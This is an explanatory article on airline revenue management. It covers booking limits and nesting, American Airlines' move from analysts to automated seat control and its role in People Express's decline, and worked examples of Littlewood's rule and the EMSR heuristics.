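# Airline revenue management: automated booking limits and the analysts who override them

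## What booking limits are and who sets them

Airline revenue management is the practice of deciding which fares to offer for a fixed number of seats as departure approaches, to earn the most revenue. Airlines called it yield management in the 1980s, and some still do. Passengers in the same cabin may pay half a dozen different fares, and for each of the lower fares the airline sets a booking limit in advance, which is the maximum number of seats it will sell at that fare. Software has calculated these limits since the 1980s, but airline analysts still review them and change some.

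### Why the mix of fares matters

An unsold seat is worth nothing once the aircraft has left. Most of what a flight costs is also fixed by then, and one more passenger adds little to it. For that reason, as McGill and van Ryzin, in *Revenue Management*, explained in a 1999 survey of the field, an airline that wants the most profit can usually just aim for the most revenue. Even a very cheap ticket is worth selling if the seat would otherwise fly empty. (One early paper in the same literature, they mention, is about discounting unsold bagels.)

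Booking limits are hard to set because the airline must accept or refuse low-fare requests before it knows how many high-fare requests will follow. Vacationers tend to book early and business travellers late, and *An Airline Seat Management Model for a Single Leg Route* notes that many airlines enforce this pattern by requiring advance purchase for their lower fares. In the early 1970s BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, sold "earlybird" tickets only to people who booked at least 21 days ahead.

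*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) uses two years of internal records from a large, unnamed US airline, covering nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes. Average fares rose by more than 70% over the last 120 days before departure, but bookings came in fastest during the final week, when fares were highest.

An airline that holds back too few seats for these late buyers has to turn some of them away, which the trade calls spill. If it holds back too many, seats fly empty that a cheaper passenger would have taken, and that is spoilage. Belobaba (2006), in *Introduction to Revenue Management*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put numbers on both errors with a made-up 200-seat flight:

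| | Tight limits on cheap seats | Balanced limits | Loose limits on cheap seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at $420 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Sold at $360 | 23 | 23 | 13 |
| Sold at $230 | 22 | 19 | 14 |
| Sold at $180 | 30 | 37 | 55 |
| Sold at $120 | 15 | 40 | 68 |
| Passengers | 110 | 136 | 160 |
| Average fare | $263 | $230 | $189 |
| Total revenue | $28,940 | $31,250 | $30,160 |

The flight with the highest average fare earns the least revenue, and the fullest flight doesn't earn the most. An airline that judged its staff only on average fare, or only on how full its flights were, would encourage them to make decisions that reduce revenue.

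In the right-hand column, sales at $420 are half of what they were under tight limits, even though forty seats are still empty and the airline had no need to turn anyone away. The most likely explanation is that some passengers who would have paid $420 saw a cheaper ticket on sale and bought it. This is called buy-down, and it means that loose limits can lose money even on a flight that never fills. This is a classroom example, so the size of the differences can't be used to estimate the effect at a real airline.

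### The vocabulary, on one flight

A flight might have 100 seats and three fares: $400, $250 and $150. Each fare belongs to a *fare class*, a group of tickets with its own price level and conditions that the airline opens or closes for sale as a unit. Airlines label the classes with letters, using Y for full-fare coach and others such as B, M and Q for discounted coach. The $150 class might require purchase three weeks ahead and allow no refund.

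A *booking limit* is the maximum number of seats an airline will sell in a fare class and all cheaper classes combined. Suppose the limit is 40 for the cheapest class, at $150, and 75 for the next class, at $250. If the airline has already sold 40 seats at $150, it can sell 35 at $250 before that class closes too. If it has instead sold 50 seats at $250 and none at $150, it can sell only 25 at $150, although the limit for that class is 40.

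A *protection level* describes the same decision from the other end: it is the number of seats withheld from cheaper classes for expected higher-fare passengers. A limit of 40 on the $150 class leaves 60 seats protected for people paying $250 or $400. A limit of 75 on the $250 class leaves 25 protected for the $400 passengers alone. (The figures 40 and 75 are pure assumption. A real airline gets them from a calculation that weighs the cheap fare now against the chance of a dearer one later.)

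This arrangement is called *nesting* because each class can draw on its own seats and on those of every class below it. The airline never refuses a customer willing to pay $400 while any seat is left. Older reservations systems instead divided the cabin into separate blocks, say 25 seats at $400, 35 at $250 and 40 at $150. Belobaba pointed out that an airline using separate blocks could refuse the 26th full-fare customer while cheaper seats sat unsold.

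A *leg* is one flight between a take-off and the next landing. An *itinerary* is a passenger's whole trip from origin to destination, over one or more legs. Someone who takes the 100-seat flight and then changes planes for another city has one itinerary with two legs, and occupies a seat on both. The ticket price covers the whole trip, so the example's fares of $400, $250 and $150 apply only to passengers whose trip ends where the first flight lands.

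Airlines also overbook, selling more tickets than the aircraft has seats, because some passengers don't turn up. The 100 in the example might therefore be 106 in the airline's computer. Overbooking is legal in the United States and, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Bumping & Oversales*, usually goes smoothly but sometimes leaves a passenger without a seat. Three specialists interviewed for *Airline Consumer Protections*, a report by the US congressional watchdog GAO, thought some airlines might offer fewer discounted tickets if overbooking were banned.

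### From the schedule to the sale

Long before seats go on sale, the airline's network planners decide which routes to fly, how often, and with what size of aircraft. This fixes the 100 seats. A pricing department then sets the fares and their conditions and files them with ATPCO, a company founded by airlines to collect fares and distribute them to the reservation systems that travel agents use. ATPCO counts more than 357 million fares in its database and 17.6 million changes to fares or rules every day. Revenue management takes both the schedule and the filed fares as given.

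The revenue management system first uses bookings from past departures, recorded by flight and fare class, to forecast how many people will ask for each class on each future flight. An optimization program then combines the forecast with the fares and the number of seats to calculate booking limits. In the 1970s, BOAC's staff could not make the same decision with a simple rule, such as protecting a fixed share of every cabin, because booking behaviour varied too much by season, weekday, time of day and route.

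Software runs the forecast and the optimization by itself because a major airline has too many booking limits for any department to check, let alone set. Belobaba considered a major US airline with 2,000 legs a day, ten classes on each, and 300 days of departures open for booking, which comes to six million booking limits in force at any one time.

The limits are then sent to the reservations system, which sells the tickets. In the classic design, the limits are calculated overnight, and the system only looks up whether a class is open or closed when a request arrives. McGill and van Ryzin cite a figure of five thousand transactions a second for a large reservations system at its busiest in the mid-1990s, which left no time for more than a lookup. Shoppers see the cheapest class still open whose conditions their trip meets. In the records that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, 91% of purchases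 were at the lowest fare available.

Bookings and cancellations then flow back into the database. The system compares them with its forecast, revises the forecast, and recalculates the limits, either at fixed points before departure or when bookings are unexpectedly high or low. The anonymous airline's system does this daily. In a later lecture, *Airline Revenue Management*, Belobaba credited these revisions with a substantial part of the revenue from managing the fare mix. The revisions can also make a fare disappear on Tuesday and return on Thursday without anyone at the airline considering that flight.

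Booking limits affect what people book, and the next forecast is based on those bookings. If the $150 class closed five weeks before departure, the airline will typically have no record of the people who wanted it afterwards. A forecast based on sales figures alone would treat demand for that class as having stopped on the day it closed.

An analyst can intervene at several points in this process. Any change a person makes to the system's forecast, controls or data is an *override*; a change to the forecast alone is a *forecast adjustment*. On the example flight, an analyst might raise expected demand at $400, close the $150 class directly, or remove a week of abnormal bookings from the history. Closing the class stops its sales on one departure, whereas a changed forecast goes through the optimization and can shift every limit on the flight.

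Airlines deliberately design these systems so that analysts can intervene. The systems in Belobaba's lecture let analysts "review, accept or reject recommendations", and a diagram in United Airlines' slide presentation *UP from the Abyss* (2022) includes "user adjustments" among the inputs to the company's revenue management system. American Airlines' yield analysts are expected to keep demand forecasts up to date and adjust seat availability using the bid price, the estimated value of the next seat on a flight leg, according to the company's job advertisement *Analyst, Revenue Management Pricing & Yield Management*.

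The usual reason for letting analysts override booking limits is that they know things the booking history doesn't contain. IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives sporting events as an example. When a cup final moves to a new city, that city's past bookings don't reflect it, but an analyst can read about it in the newspaper. McGill and van Ryzin described manual intervention in the 1990s as the exception, used for critical markets or ahead of a change in prices. Routine intervention would hardly have been possible with six million limits.

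### Pricing and inventory control

*Pricing* determines which fares exist, and *inventory control* determines which of them are open on a given flight at a given moment. The booking limits that software took over belong to inventory control, so the common claim that an algorithm sets air fares has been only half true for most of the history of revenue management. An IATA white paper treats price and inventory as separate concepts and describes airlines as still applying price points fixed in advance to limited allocations of seats.

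The United Airlines slides illustrate the difference with nine filed coach fares for one route, ranging from $50 for a non-refundable ticket bought three weeks ahead to $600 for a refundable one with no deadline. A second list, for departures on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2022, shows the same fares at the same prices, but with some marked closed. For a buyer who finds the $50 fare missing, the price has gone up, but the airline has only stopped selling one of its products for departures that day.

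Hortaçsu and colleagues describe how an airline's pricing department and its optimization program can work against each other. Suppose the pricing department files a $50 fare to match a competitor. The program may calculate from the demand forecast that every seat is worth more than $50 and allot none to the new fare, so customers cannot buy it. The program at this airline uses no information about competitors, so the airline's price can match a competitor's only if someone in pricing has filed a matching fare and the program happens to leave it open.

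Pricing and inventory control also have separate defences against buy-down. Pricing attaches conditions to cheap tickets that business travellers dislike. According to Belobaba, in October 2001 American Airlines sold a Boston–Seattle round trip for $458 to people who booked 21 days ahead, stayed over a Saturday night and flew on certain days, and for $2,262 to people who accepted no conditions. Inventory control can only close the cheap class. It has less reason to do so when the conditions work well, because the passengers it would protect seats for would not buy the cheap ticket anyway.

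Job listings that Hortaçsu and colleagues collected show separate pricing and revenue management departments at all the major US airlines, and at low-cost and newly founded ones as well. A revenue management analyst who thinks a fare is too low usually can't change it but can change the forecast or the booking limits, so some overrides may be attempts to correct a price indirectly.

### When to overrule the system

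Suppose five weeks before departure the 100-seat flight has sold its $150 tickets much faster than forecast. There may be a conference in town, in which case late demand for $400 tickets will be strong too and the airline should protect more seats. Or the usual holidaymakers may have booked earlier this year, and extra protection would leave seats empty. The software has data only on bookings. The analyst may know about the conference, or may only think the flight "looks strong", and has thousands of other flights to review.

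If an analyst protects ten more seats and the flight leaves with 97 people on board, the airline still can't be sure the change helped. A full aircraft might have earned more with a different mix of fares, the airline has no record of the people turned away at $150, and it can't rerun the flight with the system's own limits. Airlines therefore have to work out when a person should change the system's recommendation and how to tell whether the change helped.

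## How American Airlines automated seat allocation, and why People Express failed

American Airlines took more than 25 years to move seat control from people to software. It began research in the early 1960s, and its full system, DINAMO, was in place by 1988. In January 1985, American cut its lowest fares to compete with People Express, a discount airline that disappeared two years later. American's analysts were then still doing much of the work that DINAMO later took over, although popular histories often connect the system with the fare cut.

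### From overbooking to discount seats

The booking records came from Sabre, a computerised reservations network that American developed with IBM after the airline's president met an IBM salesman on a flight in 1953. Sabre had two mainframes in New York State connected to 1,500 terminals across the United States and Canada, according to *American Airlines*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research (the use of mathematics to plan how organisations run).

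American's researchers worked on overbooking first. Until 1978 the US government set air fares and discounts were rare, so an airline had little to gain from choosing between passengers. It could still lose money on people who reserved a seat and didn't turn up. When Marvin Rothstein joined American in 1960 to manage systems analysis, some executives claimed the airline never overbooked on purpose, while others knew the whole industry did. Rothstein collected evidence that the latter were right. In 1967 he and a colleague, A. W. Stone, presented the method American used to choose its booking levels.

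American introduced its discount Super Saver fares in April 1977, when charter airlines had begun selling seats far below the scheduled fares and American's own aircraft were flying about half full. Passengers had to buy Super Savers in advance, and American limited the number on each flight. At first it set the limit at 30% of the seats on every departure but, as at BOAC, a fixed share was too many seats for some flights and too few for others. American therefore built databases of past bookings and trained analysts to vary the number by flight.

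The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 then freed US airlines, in stages, to choose their own routes and fares. *Yield Management in the Airline Industry* (Donovan, 2005) describes how American's staff in this period used Sabre to compare how quickly each fare category was selling with the rate they had predicted. When the two differed, they changed the number of seats in the category. Robert Crandall, who set up the process and later ran the airline, named it yield management.

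Other airlines also relied on their staff well into the 1980s. Belobaba (1987) surveyed industry practice in *Air Travel Demand and Airline Seat Inventory Management* and called seat control an "ad-hoc process which depends heavily on human judgement".

### Three smaller problems

American's operations research group developed the models behind DINAMO. The group grew from 13 people in 1982 to about 75 five years later. By 1992 it had become American Airlines Decision Technologies, a business with about 700 staff that also worked for outside clients.

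Seat control was too large and too difficult for the group to solve as one problem. As Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow (1992), in *Yield Management at American Airlines*, explain, the group split it into three parts:

- *Overbooking* sets the total number of reservations to accept on a flight.
- *Discount allocation* divides those reservations among the fares, by means of booking limits.
- *Traffic management* chooses between passengers on different itineraries, such as someone flying only from Chicago to Phoenix and someone who started in New York and changes planes in Chicago.

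These three decisions affect one another. The number of no-shows depends partly on how many passengers can cancel without penalty, which depends on how many discount tickets the airline has sold. The right number of discount tickets depends on how many connecting passengers want the same seats. Each connecting passenger also takes a seat on another flight, where the airline faces the same three decisions. A single model would therefore have to cover the whole network, with uncertain demand for every fare on every itinerary. American instead used a separate model for each decision and combined the three results to get the final number of seats for sale. Separate models ignore some of these effects, but each is small enough to solve.

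*Airlines Rely on Technology To Manipulate Fare Structure* (McCartney, 1997), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes all three decisions on one departure. American's Flight 2015 from Chicago to Phoenix had 125 coach seats and seven groups of fares, from $238 to $1,404 for a round trip. Four weeks before departure, American had sold 69 seats, and its computer began to limit the cheaper groups. A week later the computer closed the bottom three, so a customer in Chicago could no longer find a ticket for $300 or less. A customer in New York could still buy an advance-purchase fare to Phoenix that connected to the same flight, because fares for the longer trip were higher and the flight from New York to Chicago had plenty of room. The day before departure, American had 130 bookings and was still offering five more seats at full fare, because it expected ten people not to show up. The flight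 left full, and nobody was bumped.

DINAMO (Dynamic Inventory and Maintenance Optimizer) combined the three parts. Donovan, citing an earlier account by Voneche, reports that American had fully implemented it by 1988. Parts of it may have been running in 1986, but even that was a year after the 1985 fare cut.

Before DINAMO, analysts had to look through bookings to find flights that were selling too fast or too slowly. DINAMO identified these flights for them, and the analysts examined each one with software that could recalculate its booking limits. Donovan doesn't say what share of flights still went to an analyst. He reports that analysts' output rose by 30%, but he doesn't explain how it was measured, and higher output doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. He also reports that spoilage fell to an estimated 3% or so, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

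### The fares of January 1985

People Express began flying from Newark in April 1981 with three Boeing 737s. Its founder, Donald Burr, had been an executive at the airline Texas International. According to AirlineGeeks' *Grounded* (2025), People Express sold tickets on board instead of at ticket desks, trained its employees to do several jobs, and within a few years was flying to dozens of US cities and to London.

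People Express had such low costs that the older airlines would lose money even on full aircraft if they matched its fares on every seat, as INFORMS (2010) explains in its magazine *Analytics*. But they would lose passengers if they charged more. American therefore matched the low fares on part of each aircraft and kept the other seats for business travellers who booked late.

On 17 January 1985 American announced its Ultimate Super Saver fares. The Flying Moose's blog post *How American Airlines weaponised data* lists Chicago to Dallas at $79, down from $265, and Chicago to Los Angeles at $109, down from $403.

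A hypothetical example shows why American's limit on these seats mattered. Suppose a flight from Chicago to Dallas has 150 seats. Eighty people will pay $265, and far more than 150 will pay $79. The people looking for cheap tickets book first.

| American's policy | Sold at $265 | Sold at $79 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old fare | 80 | 0 | $21,200 |
| Cut every seat to $79 | 0 | 150 | $11,850 |
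| Sell up to 70 seats at $79 | 80 | 70 | $26,730 |
| Sell up to 40 seats at $79 | 80 | 40 | $24,360 |
| Sell up to 100 seats at $79 | 50 | 100 | $21,150 |
| Sell up to 70 seats at $79, but 21 buyers would have paid $265 | 59 | 70 | $21,165 |

Matching the fare on every seat would cost American nearly half its revenue on this flight, while matching it on only 70 seats would add about a quarter. The limit on discount seats doesn't have to be exact. If American offers 30 too few, it still earns $3,160 more than before, but if it offers 30 too many, it loses the whole gain. Cautious limits could therefore raise revenue even if analysts set them by hand, as long as aircraft were leaving with many empty seats.

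In the last row the limit is right, but 21 people who would have paid $265 buy the cheap ticket, and the gain disappears. American needed conditions on the fare to prevent this buy-down. The major airlines usually required advance purchase for their discounts and charged passengers who didn't show up a penalty of up to 50%, according to Time's *Air Pocket in the Revolution* (1986). These conditions were part of the fare's design and would have discouraged business travellers from buying the discounts whether a person or a program set the limits.

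When American attacked People Express's fares in January 1985, it had computers for storing and displaying bookings and some way of predicting them, but not yet the complete system. An automatic optimizer was not setting the limits. McCartney writes that the early systems lacked the computing power to follow booking trends, and that airlines kept selling too many cheap seats or holding back too many expensive ones. He still credits Crandall with the first true yield management system, which is reasonable if the term includes the analysts and their procedures.

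### The decline of People Express

Burr blamed American's fares for People Express's losses. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on revenue management quotes him as saying that the airline had made money every year until 1985, when it "tipped right over" into losses of $50 million a month. He said the change came when American introduced its Ultimate Super Savers.

The published results support him on the timing better than on the amount. People lost $5.7 million in the first half of 1985, just after the new fares appeared, but that is less than $1 million a month at an airline whose revenue for the year was nearly $1 billion. The Flying Moose's statement that People was "deeply in the red" by the middle of 1985 doesn't fit this figure.

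The large losses came a year later. Time put the loss for the first half of 1986 at an estimated $103 million, or about $17 million a month. The second quarter was worse than the first, with a loss of $74.5 million according to *People Express*, a Los Angeles Times article of September 1986. That is about $25 million a month, half of Burr's figure. The airline may have had one month as bad as he described, but on these numbers it didn't go from profit to losing $50 million a month as soon as American cut its fares.

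Between the two half-years, in the autumn of 1985, People bought Frontier Airlines for $300 million. Frontier was based in Denver, where it was already losing money in a fare war with United and Continental. The industry wondered why People wanted to join that fight (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Burr told his employees that the airline needed "critical mass" to survive among bigger competitors.

Frontier's rivals, especially Continental, responded with discounts of their own. The Christian Science Monitor reported in January 1987 that Frontier had cost People $10 million a month for nearly nine months, and said the purchase had perhaps done more damage than anything else. At that rate, Frontier would account for about $60 million of the $103 million that People lost in the first half of 1986. The other $43 million comes to roughly $7 million a month, still much worse than the year before. This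 division is rough because the $10 million is a newspaper's round figure and the half-year loss is an estimate.

People Express kept changing course while its losses grew. In February 1986 it took over Britt Airways, a Midwestern commuter airline that could bring passengers to its Newark flights. Then Burr announced leather seats and a first-class cabin for an airline known for offering no frills. In June he said that People Express might sell part or all of itself.

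People sold itself too late to bargain from a strong position. August was the only month that summer when it carried enough passengers to take in more cash than it spent, and by mid-September outside estimates of its remaining cash ranged from $25 million to $50 million. That month it agreed to sell itself to Texas Air, a holding company run by Frank Lorenzo, Burr's former boss at Texas International. Early in 1987, Texas Air merged People into Continental, which it also owned. Burr was due to become a vice president at Continental.

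### Was yield management the cause?

Burr's explanation has a plausible mechanism. People Express depended on fares that its rivals couldn't afford to match. Once American could match them on selected seats, a traveller willing to book early could get better service for a similar price, while American went on charging business travellers more. People Express's results did worsen after January 1985, even excluding the losses at Frontier. Burr may also have bought Frontier because of this pressure, in which case the purchase was not an entirely separate cause.

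However, he was hardly a neutral witness, since it is easier for a chief executive to blame a rival's technology than his own $300 million purchase. Analysts interviewed in June 1986 for The Christian Science Monitor's *The turbulence People Express flew into* mentioned tougher competition from the big airlines, but they also blamed overly rapid expansion, late flights and poor customer service. Marc Klee, who worked for a mutual fund that invested in aviation, said People had been in "modest trouble for a number of years" and warned that it couldn't keep adding to its debt.

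People would also have struggled to copy American's methods. Time reported that it had only two fares to most destinations, peak and off-peak, and sold few tickets in advance. An airline with one price per flight has no higher-fare passengers to protect seats for, and without many advance sales it has little booking history to forecast from. People would have had to change its fares and the way it took reservations before a program like DINAMO could help it much.

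People Express also overbooked frequently. Because it sold tickets on board, many passengers could probably reserve a seat and stay home without losing any money, which would have made no-shows harder to predict. Overbooking was the first part of the problem that American had studied, and it had been working on it since the 1960s. By 1985 the major airlines could also discourage no-shows with penalties on their discount tickets.

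American used the same computers to allocate seats and to sell them. Travel agents used reservation networks run by American and United, and People Express didn't plan to put its schedule into them until the summer of 1986. American could therefore advertise a low fare and show it on agents' screens across the country, where People Express's flights were missing. Some of the advantage that later accounts credit to yield management may have come from these reservation networks.

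Industry conditions made low fares more likely whatever American did. US airlines had increased capacity by 43% since deregulation, from 382 billion to 547 billion seat-miles (one seat flown one mile), according to Time. American was also unusually strong financially. Charlier and Brown (1987), in *American Air Attendants Seek to Topple Two-Tier Pay*, reported that its parent company took in about 40% of the industry's operating earnings in 1986. American paid newer flight attendants on a lower scale than longer-serving ones, and said it couldn't survive without holding down costs. Lower labour costs would have helped it sustain a fare war under any method of seat control.

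At most, the episode supports the claim that limiting discount seats made it cheaper for a large airline to fight a low-fare rival. It can't show how much of People's decline came from those limits, because American introduced the limits, the lower fares and the conditions as one package, and People bought Frontier the same year. It also can't show that software chose better limits than analysts, who were still making many of those decisions. American later estimated that its models had brought in $1.4 billion over three years, but that estimate, which Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow published in 1992, covers a period after People was gone.

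At Western Airlines, Belobaba compared a sample of real flights whose booking limits a program set and revised automatically with flights that staff managed under similar conditions using the airline's existing methods. The automated flights had a lower yield (revenue per passenger for each mile flown), but they carried more passengers and earned more in total.

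## Setting booking limits on a single flight

The program that Western Airlines tested against its own staff in early 1987 used the expected marginal seat revenue (EMSR) model. Belobaba (1989), in *Application of a Probabilistic Decision Model to Airline Seat Inventory Control*, acknowledged that the program ignored several important parts of the problem. EMSR extends a rule for two fares that Ken Littlewood of BOAC presented to a meeting of airline analysts in October 1972. Littlewood's *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972, reprinted 2005) also introduced the idea of maximising the revenue on each flight instead of the number of passengers.

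### Littlewood's rule

Suppose the 100-seat flight has only two fares, $400 and $250, and everyone who wants the cheaper ticket books first. When a customer asks for a seat at $250, the airline can sell it or keep it for a $400 customer who may never call. If the chance of selling it at $400 is 80%, keeping it is worth $320 on average, so the airline should refuse the $250. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth only $200, so the airline should accept. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is 250/400, or 62.5%.

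Each extra seat the airline holds back is less likely to sell. One $400 customer is enough to fill the first protected seat, but the twentieth stays empty unless twenty turn up. The airline should therefore keep adding protected seats until the next one is worth less than the cheap fare. Write p₁ for the higher fare, p₂ for the lower one, and D₁ for the number of people who will ask for the higher fare. The best protection level is the largest number y for which

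p₁ × P(D₁ ≥ y) > p₂

where P(D₁ ≥ y) is the probability that at least y people ask. This is Littlewood's rule, and with two fares it gives the exact answer.

To use it, the airline needs a forecast of D₁ that includes the uncertainty. Suppose demand at $400 follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 7, so demand falls between 13 and 27 on about two flights in three. Because passenger counts are whole numbers, the table treats anything above 17.5 on the curve as 18 or more passengers.

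| Seat protected for the $400 fare | Chance that it sells | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 93% | $373 |
| 15th | 78% | $314 |
| 17th | 69% | $277 |
| 18th | 64% | $256 |
| 19th | 58% | $234 |
| 20th | 53% | $211 |
| 25th | 26% | $104 |

The 18th seat is worth slightly more than $250 and the 19th slightly less, so the airline protects 18. A formula gives the same result without the table:

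y = mean + z × standard deviation

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p₂/p₁ of the area to its right. When that share is 62.5%, z is −0.319, and 20 − 0.319 × 7 = 17.8.

The airline protects two seats fewer than the average number of $400 customers because its two possible mistakes have different costs. A protected seat that stays empty loses $250, while a seat sold too early loses only the $150 difference between the fares. If the lower fare were $150, the costs would be the other way round and the airline would protect 22 seats. Greater uncertainty moves the answer further from the mean in the same direction. With a standard deviation of 14, the airline would protect about 16 seats against the $250 fare. (Gallego and Topaloglu (2019), in *Single Resource Revenue Management with Independent Demands*, a textbook chapter, state this effect the wrong way round in their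 text, although their formula is right.)

The formula doesn't include aircraft size or demand for the $250 fare. Holding the 18th seat is worth $256 to the airline whether 10 people or 200 want the cheaper ticket.

Littlewood's rule can also lead to poor service for the airline's best customers. If discount passengers take every seat open to them, the airline has to turn away at least one $400 customer whenever 19 or more request a seat, which happens on 58% of flights. On average it turns away about four of them per flight. Gallego and Topaloglu point out that a rival could protect more seats than the rule gives, lose some revenue for a while, and attract these customers. The first airline would then see fewer full-fare bookings, conclude that demand had fallen, and protect even fewer seats. One remedy is to add a penalty for lost goodwill to the higher fare when calculating the protection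 level. On the example flight, a $100 penalty changes the ratio to 250/500 and raises the protection level from 18 to 20.

### From two fares to several

With the $150 class back on sale, the airline needs a second protection level, against $150 customers. Suppose demand at $250 has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10.

Belobaba's first version, now known as EMSRa, applies Littlewood's rule to each pair of classes and adds the results. To limit sales at $150, it protects 22.2 seats for the $400 class and 27.5 for the $250 class, a total of 49.7, or about 50.

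Adding separate protection levels doesn't account for high demand in one class offsetting low demand in another. Suppose the airline split its $400 class into two classes, still at $400, each with half the customers and independent demand. The passengers are the same, but EMSRa would protect 23.2 seats for them instead of 22.2.

EMSRb avoids this by combining the higher classes into one imaginary class before it applies the rule. On the example flight, the full calculation has five steps:

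1. Compare the top class with the middle one. The ratio is 250/400, and the airline protects 17.8 seats, or about 18, as before.
2. Combine demand for the top two classes. The mean is 20 + 30 = 50. The standard deviation is the square root of 7² + 10², or 12.2, which is less than 7 + 10 because the two classes won't always be high or low together.
3. Average their fares, weighted by expected demand: (20 × $400 + 30 × $250) / 50 = $310.
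4. Apply Littlewood's rule to the imaginary $310 class and the $150 class. The ratio is 150/310, or 48.4%, for which z is 0.04. The protection level is 50 + 0.04 × 12.2 = 50.5, and in whole seats the rule gives 50.
5. Subtract each protection level from the 100 seats.

| Fare class | Seats protected from it | Booking limit |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0 | 100 |
| $250 | 18 | 82 |
| $150 | 50 | 50 |

A fourth class would need one more round of the same steps, with the top three classes combined. With this forecast, the limits assumed at the start, 75 seats for the $250 class and 40 for the $150 class, are too low by seven and ten seats respectively.

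### How close EMSR comes to the best limits

EMSRa and EMSRb are heuristics, rules that usually give good answers but don't guarantee the best one. In the fourth step above, EMSRb treats everyone who will fill the protected seats as paying the average fare of $310, though each customer actually pays $250 or $400. The average doesn't reflect that the $250 customers book first and so have the first chance to take an extra seat.

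The error makes EMSRb undervalue the 51st protected seat on the example flight. Under EMSRb the seat is worth $149.94, six cents less than the cheap fare, so the airline doesn't protect it. In an exact calculation, 18 of the 51 seats are reserved for $400 customers, so the extra seat goes to a $250 customer only if at least 33 of them ask. The chance of that is 40%, which adds about $100 to the seat's value. Otherwise the seat remains available to $400 customers, which adds another $57 on average. The seat is therefore worth $157, and the airline should protect it.

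EMSRb has set the limit on the $150 class one seat too high. The mistake costs at most about $7 on a flight that earns more than $20,000 when the cheap class sells out.

Around 1990, several researchers worked out how to find the best limits for any number of nested classes. McGill and van Ryzin credit Curry, Wollmer, McGill, and Brumelle and McGill. In *Airline Seat Allocation with Multiple Nested Fare Classes*, Brumelle and McGill (1993) also proved that under the usual assumptions no other policy beats fixed limits, even one that reacts to bookings as they arrive. Their conditions for the best limits match EMSR's for the top two classes. For lower classes they use joint probabilities, such as the chance that demand for the top class exceeds its protection level and combined demand for the top two classes exceeds theirs.

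Gallego and Topaloglu compared the methods on a flight with five fares of $100, $60, $40, $35 and $15 and average demand of 15, 40, 50, 55 and 120:

| Seats protected for | Exact | EMSRa | EMSRb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top class | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Top two | 54 | 53 | 54 |
| Top three | 101 | 97 | 102 |
| Top four | 169 | 171 | 166 |

Both heuristics earned close to the maximum revenue. In two further examples, each simulated 500,000 times, their protection levels were considerably further from the exact ones, but revenue was still close. EMSRa did slightly better in one and EMSRb in the other, so these examples don't show that EMSRb, the newer version, is always better. Revenue changes little because the seats the methods disagree on are worth nearly the same whether the airline sells them now or holds them for higher fares.

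The difference shrinks further when an airline recalculates its limits. *Revenue Impacts of Airline Yield Management* (Mak, 1992), a thesis that Belobaba supervised, reports that the exact limits earn marginally more if the airline sets them once, but that the advantage becomes negligible if it updates them periodically before departure.

However, these results depend on demand that looks like an airline's. McGill and van Ryzin cite a proof by Robinson that the EMSR method can perform arbitrarily badly when demand follows more unusual distributions. They say EMSRb seems to come closer to the best limits than the original version does.

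For a while, some supporters of the heuristics thought they were optimal. By the time researchers had compared them with exact solutions in the 1990s, airlines had already built the heuristics into their systems and were reluctant to change. Gallego and Topaloglu attribute this reluctance partly to the small gain from switching and partly to people's preference for methods they understand. Some users also felt that the heuristics coped better with forecasting errors. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) uses EMSRb in its simulations because of the heuristic's "pervasive use in practice".

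### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that passengers buying cheaper fares book first, that demand in one fare class is independent of demand in the others, and that the forecast is right. It also leaves out cancellations, group bookings and connecting passengers.

In practice, bookings for different fare classes overlap in time. Mak based his simulations on a major US airline's domestic bookings from the summer of 1991. In that pattern, 47% of top-fare demand arrived at least two weeks before departure, and about 3% of demand for the cheapest class arrived in the final week.

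When a $400 customer books early, the airline must decide whether to keep protecting 18 seats. Most airlines use what *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) calls standard nesting. After five early sales at $400, the airline protects only 13 more seats because it assumes that five of the expected customers have already booked. This works if the total number of $400 customers is still likely to be about 20. But if the early sales are a sign of unusually strong demand, the airline will protect too few seats. Under the rarer alternative, theft nesting, it would keep protecting 18 and take the five seats from the cheaper classes. That protects too many if the $400 customers have only booked earlier than usual.

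The assumption that low-fare passengers book first is less of a problem than it seems. That order is the hardest case for an airline, because if high-fare passengers booked first, it could accept everyone in turn. McGill and van Ryzin also report a 1976 simulation by Mayer in which applying Littlewood's rule more than once before departure did as well as a more complex method that didn't assume low fares came first. *A Model for Dynamic Airline Seat Inventory Control with Multiple Seat Bookings* (Lee and Hersh, 1993) gives an exact policy for deciding on each request as it arrives, in any order.

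The independence assumption fails when the same event affects demand in several classes. If a conference increases demand at both $250 and $400, their combined demand varies more than the formula implies. If demand in the two classes always rises and falls together, the standard deviation on the example flight is 17 instead of 12.2. This hardly changes the protection level against a $150 fare, because z is close to zero. Against a $75 fare, the airline should protect 62 seats, but EMSRb would protect about 58.

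More seriously, the formula assumes independence, so it treats early sales as containing no information about late ones. If the conference makes $150 tickets sell twice as fast as expected, the formula still protects 50 seats. Van Ryzin and Talluri argue that this matters less when the forecast already accounts for the shared cause, as it can with a holiday or a busy season. The limits are wrong when the forecast omits the cause.

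The formula also assumes that demand for each class does not depend on which other classes are open. Buy-down violates this assumption, and a later variant called EMSRb-MR adjusts the fares and forecasts to account for buy-down before it calculates the limits.

Forecast errors can cost far more than the choice between EMSRb and an exact method. Suppose average demand at $400 is 30, but the airline forecasts 20 and so protects 18 seats instead of 28. If there are enough $250 customers to buy every seat offered, the error costs about $790, more than a hundred times the $7 that EMSRb loses by being inexact. Smaller errors cost much less. If the forecast of 20 were right, protecting 15 seats instead of 18 would cost about $80.

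The forecast can also have the wrong distribution even when its mean is right. McGill and van Ryzin report that standard deviations in practice range from a quarter of mean demand to more than the mean, and that the normal distribution fits worse as airlines divide demand into smaller groups. For a class with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, the normal distribution implies a 16% chance of negative demand.

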